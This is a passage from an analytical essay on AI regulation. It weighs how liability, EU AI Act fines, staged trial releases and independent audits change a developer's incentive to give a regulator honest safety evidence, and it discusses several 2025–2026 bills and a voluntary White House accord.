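Liability changes the outcome in the running example only if it exceeds the value of the release. As an earlier example showed, a company that loses more than it gains from releasing a dangerous model has no reason to mislead the regulator. But if a release is worth 1 and the company must pay 0.8 for releasing a dangerous model, it still gains 0.2 by doing so, and it clears 26% of dangerous models as before.

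The payment also has to be likely. If investigators trace the harm back to the company only one time in ten, the payment must be more than 10 to deter the company. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with sales of roughly $37 billion in the year before its listing, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion. If the company were sure of being caught, that fine would deter it from breaking a rule to save a release worth less than $1.1 billion. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the fine would deter it only if the release were worth less than about $110 million, which is probably far less than a leading model earns.

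The fine may do more to keep companies honest about evidence than to improve safety directly. The Commission can impose it for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and for refusing access to a model for evaluation. A company willing to risk a fine to release a very valuable model might not risk one for a single misleading paragraph.

Liability can also do harm, because it discourages useful products along with dangerous ones. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability with approval before launch and withdrawal after bad news. They conclude that the law should use liability to restrain experiments that bring the public little benefit, and should rule it out for activities that greatly benefit others in ways the company can't charge for. They also find that approval standards should be lenient whenever regulators use them. This seems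 to conflict with the case for a 2% standard, but their regulator can learn from the product in use and withdraw it, while the regulator in the running example makes a single decision.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find another weakness in charging for harm. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a release is worth 0.5 to a developer and would cause a harm of 10 if the model is dangerous. The developer puts the probability of danger at 2%, and the regulator puts it at 10%. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects to pay 0.2 and releases the model, although the regulator expects a harm of 1. The regulator could correct for this by charging five times the harm, but only if it knew what the developer believed.

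In one proposal, the regulator decides in two stages. It first either approves the release or requires a trial with a set number of users. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to choose between a full release and withdrawal. In the model, this gives the best outcome for society, whereas a tax set in advance can lead the developer to experiment too much.

A trial release can reduce the number of dangerous models that reach the whole public, provided the regulator doesn't relax its demands at the first stage. Suppose each cleared model in the running example goes to 1% of its users first, that a dangerous model does 1% of its full harm during this trial, and that the trial reveals 80% of the dangerous models. If the company still clears 70 models, seven of them dangerous, about 1.4 dangerous models reach the whole public. The regulator's average loss falls from 1 to 0.45.

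But with the trial in place, the regulator would rather try out a model it knows nothing about than block it, since its average loss would be 0.86 instead of 1. The company then doesn't need to give an honest alarm about any model. If it says nothing, all 90 enter the trial, and about 5.4 dangerous ones get through. The company gets 68 models fully released instead of 64. To keep most of the benefit, the regulator has to keep requiring a good all-clear before the trial, although it would be tempted to drop the requirement.

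Like any limited release, a trial misses dangers that show up late or only among many users, and it helps only if the company can reverse it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw its model after the trial, which is realistic if the model runs on the developer's own computers but not if anyone has been able to download its files. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies cases in which undoing a decision is costly, and identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reopen it.

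### The laws and the White House accord

Rules for AI developers at the end of 2026 focus far more on who checks the developer than on how safe a model must be. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

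An audit of this kind mainly raises the sender's credibility. In the running example, once credibility is high enough for the regulator to listen, raising it further leaves the false all-clear rate at 26%, because the company can then announce a looser rule. The Illinois audit would make all-clears more informative if the framework set a strict standard, but the developer writes the framework. The audit would also help an audience that had been trusting the company too much.

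The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models commits the companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, so some of the evidence is outside the developer's control.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with those who check AI developers and their systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI developers, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence if someone sued over harm. The developer pays for this kind of all-clear and can shop around for it. If several bodies compete for customers, each has a reason to be a little more lenient than the others, and the defence removes some of the liability that might have kept the developer honest. The bill could have lowered the share of dangerous systems only if the state was strict about which bodies it approved. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors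 enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct, which affects whether readers can trust an audit but not what the audit must find.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic gave METR desks, laptops and the right to publish without permission. OpenAI said that its four agreements met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though he thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised separately. A company that did less than either would face no legal penalty.
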